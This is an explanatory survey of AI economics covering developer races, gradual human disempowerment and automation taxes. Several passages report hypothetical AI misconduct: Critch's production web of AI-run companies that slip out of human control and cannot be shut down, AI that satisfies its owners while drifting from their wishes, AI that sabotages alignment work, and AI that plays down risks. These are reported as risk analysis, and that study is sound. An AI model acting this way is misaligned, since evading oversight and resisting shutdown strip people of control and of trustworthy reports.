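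Restraint becomes much easier if a second developer adds to the danger. So far, the chance of disaster has been the same whether one developer builds or two. If A's joining B raised it from 50 to 55 percent, A would do better to stay out, even if it were sure that B would build. With a loss of 3,000 from disaster, an increase of about half a percentage point would be enough to keep A out. Similarly, in a comment on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the essay's author notes that holding back can become the only equilibrium at high levels of danger if a loser's AI can also cause the disaster. So a lot depends on whether developers think that taking part adds to the danger or, as with the saviour premium, reduces it.

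*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time in response to each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. There is no risk of disaster while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle, but the risk grows as it moves further beyond that point. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the firms keep pace with safety research. In between, either outcome is possible. The size of the danger matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because a leader who pauses makes both firms safer, and once its rival catches up, the rival has reason to pause too.

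Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Slowing down to match safety research would then reduce their profit growth from 20 to 10 percent a year. Both firms would prefer to slow down if racing carries a constant disaster risk of at least 10 percent a year. But each could grow even faster by pulling ahead alone, so their shared preference for a slower race isn't enough to produce one.

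Secrecy makes this temptation stronger. If a firm can hide a new model for some months, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices, and Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer this delay is, the harder pacing is to sustain. But *Information Hazards in AI Races* shows that learning a rival's position can also make a race more dangerous, although it can make the race safer if a developer far behind gives up. Tan expects openness to calm a race while everyone is far from AGI, but to set off a sprint near the end, when a developer slightly behind can see that it is about to lose.

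## Could production grow while people stop benefiting from it?

Production could stop serving people if companies keep automating profitably until they trade mostly with one another and nobody lives on what they make. Unlike the catastrophe that ends a race between AI developers, this doesn't require any system to escape control. The claim that this could happen is the strongest of the four about automation in nobody's interest.

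In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined the end state as a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, in which nobody is conscious and nobody's welfare matters morally. He called it "a Disneyland with no children". A civilisation of happy machines wouldn't fit that description, but it would still have no human beneficiaries. Bostrom's scenario also doesn't explain how an economy that people built for themselves could end up like that.

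### A battery company without customers

Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, tried to work out how production could grow while people stop benefiting from it in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in progress, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The batteries end up in a car that takes a child to soccer practice.

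Then an algorithm takes over the design work, robots replace the workers, and software replaces the chief executive. Each change raises profits, so the shareholders approve. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company switches to making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happens everywhere, banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which build mines, railways and factories for one another.

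Statistics would still show growth if people stopped benefiting, because economists count a new mine as output whether or not anybody uses what it produces. Suppose people consume 60 of an economy's output of 100, and the other 40 goes into new machines. If output rises to 1,000 and people still consume 60, their share has fallen from 60 percent to 6, but they are no worse off. People stop benefiting only if their consumption falls and whoever controls the money keeps putting it into machines anyway.

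Alexander himself raised the main objection, which is that every chain of orders should lead back to somebody who wants something. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. The next companies sold to those companies, and so on. Chains of shareholders should also lead back to people, since only people had money to invest at the start.

He could think of two ways this might fail. One is that companies get stuck in a loop by accident. Suppose one company turns steel into mining robots and accepts steel as payment, while another uses mining robots to produce steel and accepts robots as payment. If a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out, 100 robots yield 1,200 tonnes, which is enough for 120 robots. The two companies can grow by a fifth each round without an outside customer.

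But the owners get nothing out of this. Each round of 100 robots leaves 200 tonnes more steel than it takes to replace them, and an owner who sold that surplus to a carmaker would be better off. The loop lasts only if nobody with a claim on the steel can collect it. Alexander's real example, a pair of bidding algorithms that drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, is far smaller in scale than two companies consuming the planet's iron.

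Production could also stop benefiting people because small errors compound. If each of a hundred layers of suppliers met 99 percent of what the layer below it wanted, the last layer's work would meet only about 37 percent of what consumers wanted. But errors compound like this only if nobody checks the result. A driver whose car won't start buys a different make next time, and every supplier in the chain then has a reason to find out what went wrong.

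Alexander concluded that most of the economy would keep serving people unless something went wrong. He didn't expect this future anyway, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive before anyone could build an economy around it. A reader of the post added that nobody can automate consumers away, because even if AI made nearly everyone's work worthless, a few million extremely rich owners would still want things.

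### From automated managers to a production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how something could go wrong without anyone intending it. His scenario begins with software that can do a manager's job, from planning cash flow to settling quarrels among staff. Companies that adopt it make more money and pull ahead of the rest, and soon most companies use it.

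Automated companies can also close deals faster, so they increasingly deal with each other. They come to form a group that supplies everything it needs, with firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, and new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this group a production web. One member then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the staff, who leave with generous retirement packages.

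For a while people do well, because the web sells them goods at very low prices. The low prices also protect the web, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or just keep them content. By the time everybody is sure that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

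Critch then retells the story with different details, but people die out in every version. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate instead of losing the business, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the web, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Some people call for a shutdown, which governments could achieve only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

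Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away. In the production web, competition keeps the process going because customers and investors go to whoever produces faster. Closing one company, or making its AI kinder, leaves room for another company to take its place. The two-firm game works similarly, since replacing firm A's managers wouldn't change the profits A earns from automating.

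The stories show that the outcome requires no particular villain. They are weaker evidence that the ending would stay the same if the details changed, because one person wrote every version and chose its ending. They also assume that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method available. A reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes turn against a product.

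### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They warn that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, and that the loss could become effectively irreversible. As the careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains in *Gradual disempowerment*, the argument starts from the observation that these systems currently serve people fairly well. Votes, consumer spending and every institution's need for human labour and thinking help keep them that way.

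A company that treats people badly loses staff and customers. A government that ruins its citizens loses their taxes, and it needs some of them as soldiers and officials. Suppose a state gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing workers. A long general strike could bankrupt it, so it has to take workers' demands seriously. If automated companies came to pay 95 percent of its taxes and software did most of its office work, the same strike would be only a nuisance. The government would then have less reason to treat people well, though it might still do so out of decency or because they vote.

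Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough parallel. Their governments can pay an army without taxing the public much, which weakens their incentive to serve the public, and many of them are autocratic. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy that saves much of the revenue for its citizens, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. The parallel suggests that institutions can survive the loss of this incentive if they are strong beforehand. It doesn't show whether they would survive if citizens' work became worthless everywhere at once.

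Production could grow while people stop benefiting from it even if no AI system deceives anyone. 80,000 Hours describes a sequence in which the first people to hand decisions to AI benefit. A financial firm beats its competitors and a politician wins an election, so others copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better plan. Officials find that they don't understand the software behind public services well enough to change it. The first signs then appear that the systems are optimizing for measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people.

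### When each safeguard depends on the others

Today, when one part of society fails, another usually resists. Voters can tax a company that pollutes, and journalists can expose a minister who protects it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken these checks all at once. Companies that earn most of a country's income can lobby its government and threaten to leave. A government that depends on those companies has less reason to protect people's incomes or their right to protest. And people who get their news and much of their companionship from AI may come to see all this as normal, and so won't vote to change it.

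*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people get the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence that this is already happening, it claims that recommendation algorithms on social media radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust within a decade. The work it cites for this is from 2014, which is too old to settle the matter.

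The first stage may also involve AI that acts less independently. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots in practice, suggests that people will compete with human–AI teams before they compete with AI alone. Suppose a columnist lets a chatbot draft her opinions and publishes three times as much. Her columns may reflect her values less well, but if readers and editors reward the volume, columnists who write their own will lose ground to her. This could happen without anyone deciding that machines should shape opinion, and every column would still carry a human name.

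In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that these accounts all include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process down. People who see what a technology is doing to them organise and fight back, and they may start before it arrives. The expectation of very powerful AI could be enough to set off a major social conflict, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Jedlička quotes a historian who describes technology as opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

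The criticism is fair, and it makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it leaves open who would win the conflict. In Critch's third version, people demand a shutdown and lose because they have come to depend on the companies. Workers can threaten to strike only while someone needs their work, so a revolt is much more likely to succeed early than late.

### Where would the unwanted resources go?

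Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what the people they serve want), challenged Critch in the discussion below his post. He asked how resources could end up somewhere no shareholder wanted them if each company's AI faithfully served its shareholders. Such a company could still automate completely, join the web and produce as efficiently as any other, but its shareholders would own the proceeds, and they would want food, water and air. Its AI would warn them about a water shortage well in advance, and would work as hard to secure water as it had worked to build factories.

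Critch replied that boards would give up their own oversight. At first, a company's AI discusses its decisions with the board. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to decide without consulting it, even when the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. All the boards wish the others would stop, but they can't strike a deal. Critch regards alignment as a matter of degree, and in his scenario each board accepts a little less of it to keep up.

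How much a board must give up depends on how much business its company would lose by being slower. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows 25 percent a year with board meetings while the other grows 30 percent without them. After ten years the first is nine times its original size and the second nearly fourteen times, so the first company's share of their combined business has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. Its owners could accept that. But if customers all buy from whichever company is slightly cheaper, the first company could lose nearly all its business by being a little slower.

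Christiano disagreed that such an AI was only slightly misaligned. He argued that if a system keeps its owners content day to day while drifting from what they really want, it has exactly the fault alignment research is trying to prevent. An aligned AI could act quickly without asking permission and still return the money when its owners asked for it.

Christiano also doubted that competition would ruin people who spend some of their wealth on themselves. Suppose most investors save 99 percent of their income and one saves only 95 percent. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the bigger spender's share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by a little under a third, and the spender ends up almost 7,000 times richer.

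Critch agreed that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when a business culture that puts efficiency above everything might develop in one country, make that country stronger, and pressure its rival to tolerate the same culture. He also thought that groups that want only to produce more could find it easier to cooperate than groups with complicated human values. Christiano couldn't see why they would cooperate, since American manufacturers that gave their methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than those that charged for them.

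The two of them were partly using "aligned" in different ways, but they also made different assumptions about the world.

| | Christiano's objection needs | Critch's scenario needs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | AI systems tell owners the truth and hand over resources when asked | AI systems satisfy owners for now, and drift as checks become rarer |
| Ownership | Shareholders can still collect what their companies earn | Shareholders keep their legal claims but can't enforce them |
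| Bargaining | Owners and governments can agree on limits where they need them | Owners and governments want limits but fail to agree |

Critch agreed with another reader that the story stops being plausible if either alignment or coordination goes much better than he fears. Both would therefore have to fail, and they could easily fail together, since a company in a hurry is more likely to rely on a system it hasn't tested properly.

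Carl Shulman, who has also written about AI races, thought that governments would manage the bargaining. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had combined economies of more than $40 trillion and China had more than $14 trillion, out of over $130 trillion for the world. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would hear that they themselves were going to die. Critch still saw at least a 10 percent chance that two or more cultures would gradually loosen their control over technology until humanity died out this century. Both Critch's estimate and Shulman's confidence are personal judgements.

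### Who would buy everything?

In the layoff model, firms lose sales because dismissed workers spend less. An economy without human customers would have to replace all human spending, and companies could provide some of the replacement. A robot factory that buys steel and electricity creates as much demand for them as a person who buys the same amount.

But companies buy steel on somebody's behalf. As long as people hold the shares, they can reinvest everything for fifty years and then change their minds. If enough of them wanted to spend their wealth, companies that sold houses and holidays would earn more than companies that made mining robots, and production would shift back towards things people use. Demand can permanently stop depending on people only if something other than a person owns the money, or if the owners lose control of it.

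*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story of the first kind. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, promising to give their earnings to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They soon do most of the producing and buying. Stock market indices track industries in which robots serve robots, and no longer reflect how well people live. The robots also come to outnumber human voters. Their spending solves the problem of demand, but only because lawmakers gave machines property and votes at the beginning.

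*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a less hostile arrangement, in which AI systems respect human property but also accumulate machines and buildings of their own. Two economies then grow side by side, and the human economy's share of the total gradually falls towards zero.

If people received 1 percent of the income of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, they would be ten times as rich as they are now. But they could still run short of things nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose land always takes a tenth of all spending. Land would then cost 1,000 times as much, and people who spent a tenth of their income on it could rent only 1 percent of it. This is perhaps the most realistic version of Critch's ending, in which machines outbid people for farmland and water without breaking a law. It can't happen while people own the land, because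 the rent they collected would keep their share of income above 1 percent.

### Why would owners lose their property?

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025) that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition doesn't force them to give the capital away. An owner can match any competitor's speed by letting an AI run the business unsupervised, and still keep the profits.

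AI systems might be allowed to earn wages, for example because people come to sympathise with them. Davidson doubts that this would make the AI systems rich. Anyone can add more AI workers by building more computers, so AI wages would probably fall to the cost of running the systems. If they didn't, governments could tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on ownership in a similar way. It proposes that AI agents act through special corporations owned by humans, and it considers the objection that this would speed up humanity's disempowerment. It replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, that owners would not want their company's assets spent on an AI's private goals, and that people could still vote and regulate AI.

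These arguments apply only to people who own something. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of humanity might own substantial capital, and that a state has less reason to look after the rest once it no longer needs its citizens' work. He therefore expects that extreme concentration of power among humans is much more likely than everyone losing power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as either concentrated power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

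Readers who discussed the gradual disempowerment paper on the forum LessWrong reached much the same view. One of them listed several conditions that make complete disempowerment less likely and asked which would fail first. One of the paper's authors answered that the refusal to give AI systems rights was the most important condition and would probably be the first to weaken. This answer is coherent, but it makes the outcome depend on a political choice that competition alone doesn't explain. The reader was still unsure and asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, that ends with AI systems in power instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. Such a story would have to explain how the shareholders lost their purchasing power and why no politician won an election by promising to feed people.

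Whether an economy serves ten thousand families or nobody may matter little to somebody with no savings. But if it serves those families, they would have every reason to keep it going. The problem would then be a conflict between a few winners and everyone else, which an agreement among the companies' owners to hold back would not solve.

### Could anyone still say stop?

People can lose control and still benefit. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions of disempowerment would look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI manages society and people are content. Davidson argues that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. But people who have given up control can't do anything if the benefits stop.

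*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Formal authority doesn't guarantee that they can regain it. A city council may have the legal right to switch off the software that runs its water supply, but if nobody remembers how to run the pumps by hand, using that right would leave the city without water. A city that trained engineers and kept the manual controls could hand over just as many decisions and take them back a week later.

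Keeping such people may be hard. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that experts learn their trade by doing routine work when they are young. If companies give that work to AI, they save money now but will have nobody to check the AI in twenty years. If AI caused the gap in young people's employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, that gap would be an early sign of this problem.

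Using a second AI as the checker helps less than one might hope. If two independent inspectors each miss 10 percent of faults, together they miss only 1 percent. But if the second AI learned from the same data and has the same blind spots, the pair can still miss 10 percent, while people feel safer than they are. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the result a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity grows explosively while human control declines. It also argues that institutions could use AI to find and train talented people faster, which might replace the lost apprenticeships. Nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

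Some systems might not have an owner to give the order. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and offers part of its income to anybody who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but the app would keep running unless the government also arrested the drivers and passengers. The government could still make the app unattractive, because the cars and passengers are on public roads.

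The most powerful systems would probably be easier to trace than an app. Davidson asks how, in practice, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI advisers. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and each would hear about the problem in time. He also sees an advantage in the slow pace of gradual disempowerment, because people could study it while it was happening and use AI to help correct it, whereas an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond.

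That advantage exists only if people are warned before they depend on the web. In Critch's story, people enjoy cheap goods for years, and everything they can measure improves while they lose the ability to do without the web. Another reason for optimism, according to Davidson, is that a moderate degree of misalignment may not last. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, and they would either be good enough to keep improving one another or make little progress. If they make little progress because they are sabotaging the work, the threat is an ordinary AI takeover. If they just have no motive to help, Davidson thinks people would probably notice and try to fix the problem, though he allows that the moderate misalignment might persist.

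Opinions about the overall danger differ widely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats the loss of human control as the default outcome even if each AI serves its user and developer, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain. No economy has ever lost its human beneficiaries, so these judgements aren't based on data from one.

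Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Systems that aren't quite aligned give their users an edge. These users adopt beliefs that justify using them, such as that an AI is entitled to pursue its own aims, even pointless ones, or that what happens in twenty years doesn't matter. They come to prefer AI that plays down the risks, and they dismiss warnings as attacks on their status. More sensible people keep their money in the stock market and hold on to some control, but they have to use the same systems to keep up, and their number shrinks every year. People gradually lose the wish to stop, although nobody takes away their power to do so, and that power may be gone by the time they want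 it back.

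## Which taxes or rules would change a firm's decision to automate?

Most government policies that help people who lose work to AI give firms no reason to automate less. A firm decides whether to automate one more job based on what it would gain. If a policy makes the owners poorer or the former workers richer without changing that gain, the firm automates as much as before.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use this test to compare remedies in their layoff model, where each firm keeps its own savings but its rivals bear most of the loss when its dismissed workers spend less. Their illustrative figures, scaled here to jobs that pay $50,000 a year, assume seven equal firms. Software does a job for $15,000 a year, saving $35,000. Fitting the software to the work costs almost nothing for the easiest job, rising steadily to $50,000 for the hardest. Dismissed workers recover 30 percent of their lost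 wages from new jobs or benefits, and used to spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff therefore costs the industry $17,500 in sales, or $2,500 per firm.

A firm counts only its own $2,500, so it keeps automating until the next job would cost $32,500 to automate, which happens at 65 percent of jobs. Firms maximising their joint profit would count the whole $17,500 and stop at 35 percent. The difference of 30 percentage points is the over-automation gap. The table applies the model's formulas to each remedy.

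| Remedy | Share of jobs firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| A 20 percent tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| A basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered wages from 30 to 65 percent | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Six of the seven firms agree to hold back | 40% (the seventh: 65%) | 35% |
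| A tax of $15,000 per automated job | 35% | 35% |

### Profit taxes and basic income

A firm that has automated half its jobs gains $7,500 by automating one more, because it saves $35,000, spends $25,000 on fitting the software and loses $2,500 in sales. A 20 percent profit tax reduces that gain to $6,000, so the firm still automates the job. Once the firm has automated 65 percent of its jobs, the gain from automating another is zero with or without the tax, so it stops at the same point. A real profit tax can affect the decision if firms deduct the cost of a machine from their taxable profits before or after they pay for it.

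If the government paid everyone $10,000 a year, employed or not, sales and profits would rise, but a layoff would still cost the industry $17,500 in sales, because the worker would have received the $10,000 anyway. The payment could slightly widen the gap if higher profits attract new firms. With fourteen firms instead of seven, each would bear only $1,250 of the lost sales and would automate 67.5 percent of its jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't apply this conclusion to every kind of basic income, and they value basic income for protecting living standards.

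### Retraining, shares and severance pay

Money that goes only to people who have lost their jobs would narrow the gap by reducing the damage automation does, as would retraining that gets them better new jobs. If they recovered 65 percent of their wages, each layoff would cost the industry $8,750 in sales, and the gap would halve. But each firm would also lose less by automating, so firms would automate slightly more than before, and retraining would not save existing jobs.

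Giving workers a share of profits makes firms automate slightly less. Workers spend part of their dividends on the industry's products, so a layoff that lowers profits reduces sales further. Even if workers received all the profits, firms would still automate 61 percent of jobs. No firm would start sharing profits for this reason, since each dollar it gave away would bring back only about 7 cents in sales.

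Severance pay looks more promising than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest, because the firm that dismisses a worker has to pay it, which lowers the gain from each layoff. They treat it as another way of replacing workers' income, and they point out that a deal between a firm and its own workers doesn't cover the losses of rival firms. But by their formulas, a legal requirement to pay $15,000 a year would cut automation to about 37 percent, nearly as far as a tax of the same size. It would do less about the fall in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI, because severance applies only to workers a firm has already hired.

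### An agreement that every firm would break

Suppose the seven firms have 100 jobs each and agree to automate only 35 percent of them. Each then earns about $306,000 a year more than it would with no automation. If one firm breaks the agreement and automates 65 percent while the others keep to it, that firm earns $531,000 more than it would with no automation. If all seven break it, the owners are still better off than before automation, but each firm earns only $81,000 more.

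An agreement among six of the seven firms doesn't solve the problem. The six stop at 40 percent because they ignore the harm to the seventh, which keeps automating and earns almost twice as much extra as they do. Firms also can't easily see how far their rivals have automated. And a firm that has replaced its staff can't quickly undo it, so retaliation may come too late to be much of a threat. A merger of all seven would end the over-automation in the model, but a real monopoly would probably raise its prices too.

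### Fifteen thousand dollars per job

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges people for each unit of an activity what that unit costs everyone else. If a layoff costs the industry ℓ in sales and there are *N* firms, the firm responsible already bears ℓ/*N*, so the tax has to cover the rest:

tax = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), where ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Here *w* is the wage, η is the share of it that dismissed workers recover, and λ is the share of their income they spend on the industry's products. With a wage of 1, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and with seven firms the tax is 0.30 of a wage. For a $50,000 job, the tax is $15,000 a year, the amount the other six firms together lose in sales. Firms still automate the easiest 35 percent of jobs, because software is cheaper for those jobs even with the tax.

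Whether owners would welcome the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. Each firm in the example pays $525,000 a year on its 35 automated jobs. If the government returns this money to firms in payments that don't depend on how much they automate, owners get the full profits of limiting automation together. If it keeps the money, each firm ends up about $300,000 worse off than with no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on displaced workers, which would also reduce the tax needed later. But workers would spend only half of that money on the industry's products, so owners would still lose. The tax can benefit both workers and owners only if owners get enough of the revenue back.

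The $15,000 is also an illustration, and nobody has estimated the right figure for a real industry. If dismissed workers recovered 90 percent of their wages instead of 30, the right tax would be about $2,100. In the model, the lost joint profit grows with the square of the distance from the best level of automation, so a $15,000 tax would then lose 36 times as much joint profit as no tax. For the same reason, half the right tax removes three quarters of the loss. A government unsure of the figures should therefore start low. It may not need this tax if falling interest rates bring the lost spending back.

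### When AI does nearly all the work

If fitting software to even the hardest job cost less than $17,500, the seven firms would maximise their joint profit by automating everything. The $15,000 tax would then raise money without saving any jobs.

The remaining problem is that most people have no wages. To address this, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend the two policies that failed their test, using a tax on profits to fund a basic income. The profit tax suits this purpose because it doesn't affect how much firms automate, and no over-automation is left to correct. In the example, households would spend half of each dollar they received on the industry's products. Owners would lose the other half, so they wouldn't pay voluntarily.

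By this stage, owners and everyone else are in conflict over who gets the income, and owners would no longer benefit from jointly limiting automation. Industries would reach this stage at different times. Call centres might get there decades before hospitals, so a government could need both kinds of policy at once.

### Robot taxes of a few percent

Other economists have recommended much lower taxes on automation, mainly to reduce inequality. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, model an economy in which robots replace people in routine jobs and make people in other jobs more productive. The government wants to support routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what they are able to earn. If the support is too generous, some highly paid people will cut their hours and claim it. A tax on robots narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes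 this less tempting and allows the government to give routine workers more support.

The best tax in this model is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next decade and 0.6 percent in the third. It then falls to zero, because by then the workers who chose routine jobs before the change and can no longer switch have retired. Young people can still choose what to learn, and generous support for routine work would give them less reason to learn something else. Governments might struggle to keep to this timetable, because each new government would want to help the people stuck in routine jobs at that point.

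In Rebelo and colleagues' model, automation raises total tax revenue. They therefore reject a more popular argument for the robot tax, Bill Gates's suggestion that taxing robots should replace the taxes displaced workers no longer pay.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning used the measured effects of robots on wages at different income levels to arrive at a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes's *Should we tax robots?* (2022). They found that the tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises, because each additional robot may affect wages less once robots are common.

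On software that costs $15,000 a year, a 5.1 percent tax is $765 and a 3.7 percent tax is $555. Both are far below the $15,000 tax, partly because neither robot-tax model includes the sales other firms lose when workers are laid off. The lower amounts therefore don't refute the higher one. Costinot and Werning's range does at least rest on wage data, though the main study behind it covers industrial robots between 1990 and 2007.

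### What would the government count?

The jobs that a general-purpose AI system does are much harder to count than the robots in a factory. If an accountant uses AI to finish in three days what used to take five, the firm may have automated 40 percent of a job, or the accountant may just have more time for the same work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax authorities could make reasonable estimates from payrolls, purchase records and audits. Those records show whom a firm employs, but not whom it would have employed without AI. A tax on dismissals would also favour a new company that never had bookkeepers over an old one that replaces them.

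Taxing the use of AI is simpler. An opinion piece in The American Prospect points out that AI companies already count tokens, the small units of text their models process, to bill large customers. But a token tax would charge the same rate per token whether the AI helps a nurse check a dose or helps replace her.

Even a perfectly measured tax could discourage automation that benefits the public, because the formula is designed to maximise firms' joint profit and leaves out customers' gains from lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that the tax has to be higher when AI produces more per task than a person, because firms then automate partly to take customers from each other. So the formula would put the highest tax on some of the most productive AI.

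If only one country taxes automation, firms can run the software in another. The worker still loses the job, and the government collects nothing. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest an international agreement or a border charge like those used for carbon. A border charge might work for steel, but customs officials would struggle to find out how a foreign insurer processes its claims.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argues in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that taxing AI would slow its development in America and leave the important decisions to China. This argument is stronger against taxing companies that develop AI than against taxing firms that use it, because a tax on use can apply equally to American and foreign models. A tax on use would still slow adoption, and therefore growth. Rebelo and colleagues find that combining a robot tax with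 higher income tax rates under the current American system would reduce inequality but also substantially reduce efficiency.

### Making workers cheaper to employ

Governments could avoid most of these measurement problems by taxing labour and machines more equally. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) reports that the best rates in Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model are about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Today's rates are 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment.

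At these rates, the firm would have kept the $40,000 worker it replaced because a machine was $4,800 a year cheaper after tax. The worker would cost the firm $48,900 and the machine $50,900. Most of the change comes from the lower tax on labour. The firm would still replace the worker if the machine were half the price.

If governments can't change general tax rates, the model supports an automation tax of about 10 percent. Firms would then automate a task only when a machine lowered its cost by more than that. The tax would stop a firm from replacing a $50,000 bookkeeper with $49,000 software, but not with $10,000 software.

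The MIT Stone Center also reports that tax cuts on capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over $162,000 for each job they created, while lower taxes on labour would have cost less than $46,000 per job. In 2025, however, the United States permanently restored the rule that lets firms deduct the full cost of software and equipment in the first year.

Equal taxes wouldn't close the gap in the layoff model, because firms would still ignore the sales their rivals lose. But the case for equal taxes doesn't depend on that model being right. In Roll Call's article, Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation similarly recommends reforms that would be sound whatever AI does to jobs, though his organisation disputes that the current tax system favours machines too much.

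### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

American lawmakers proposed several taxes on automation in these two years, but none appears to have become law. According to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, state proposals to penalise employers for replacing workers have struggled to gain support. Dizikes reports that South Korea had already reduced its incentives for firms to install robots, and that the European Union had considered a robot tax but not adopted one.

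New York's "robot tax act" comes closest to a charge per job. BillTrack50's *NY A03719* (2025) describes a surcharge on companies that replace workers with technology. The surcharge would equal the state and local taxes and fees based on the displaced worker's wage, probably a few thousand dollars for a $50,000 job. The bill was in committee in January 2026.

Another New York bill would charge some companies 2 percent of their business income if they use AI or if AI has displaced more than a set number of their employees, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01854* (2025). For a company that owes the surcharge anyway, this works like a profit tax and doesn't affect whether it automates another job. But where the surcharge depends on the number of displaced workers, a company with $100 million in business income could owe $2 million for the one layoff that puts it over the limit,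 and nothing more for the next thousand.

Three Democrats in the U.S. House introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act in August 2026. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would rise as unemployment rises above 5 percent. If AI companies passed on the 3 percent in full, software that cost $15,000 would cost $450 more, which is too little to change many firms' decisions to automate. The bill would probably do more through its spending, which would create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care.

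The bill has a different rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Representative Casar, its lead sponsor, explains in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that a company running such a model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Officials would then have to establish why a company has fewer employees, which they would not have to do under a simple tax on tokens.

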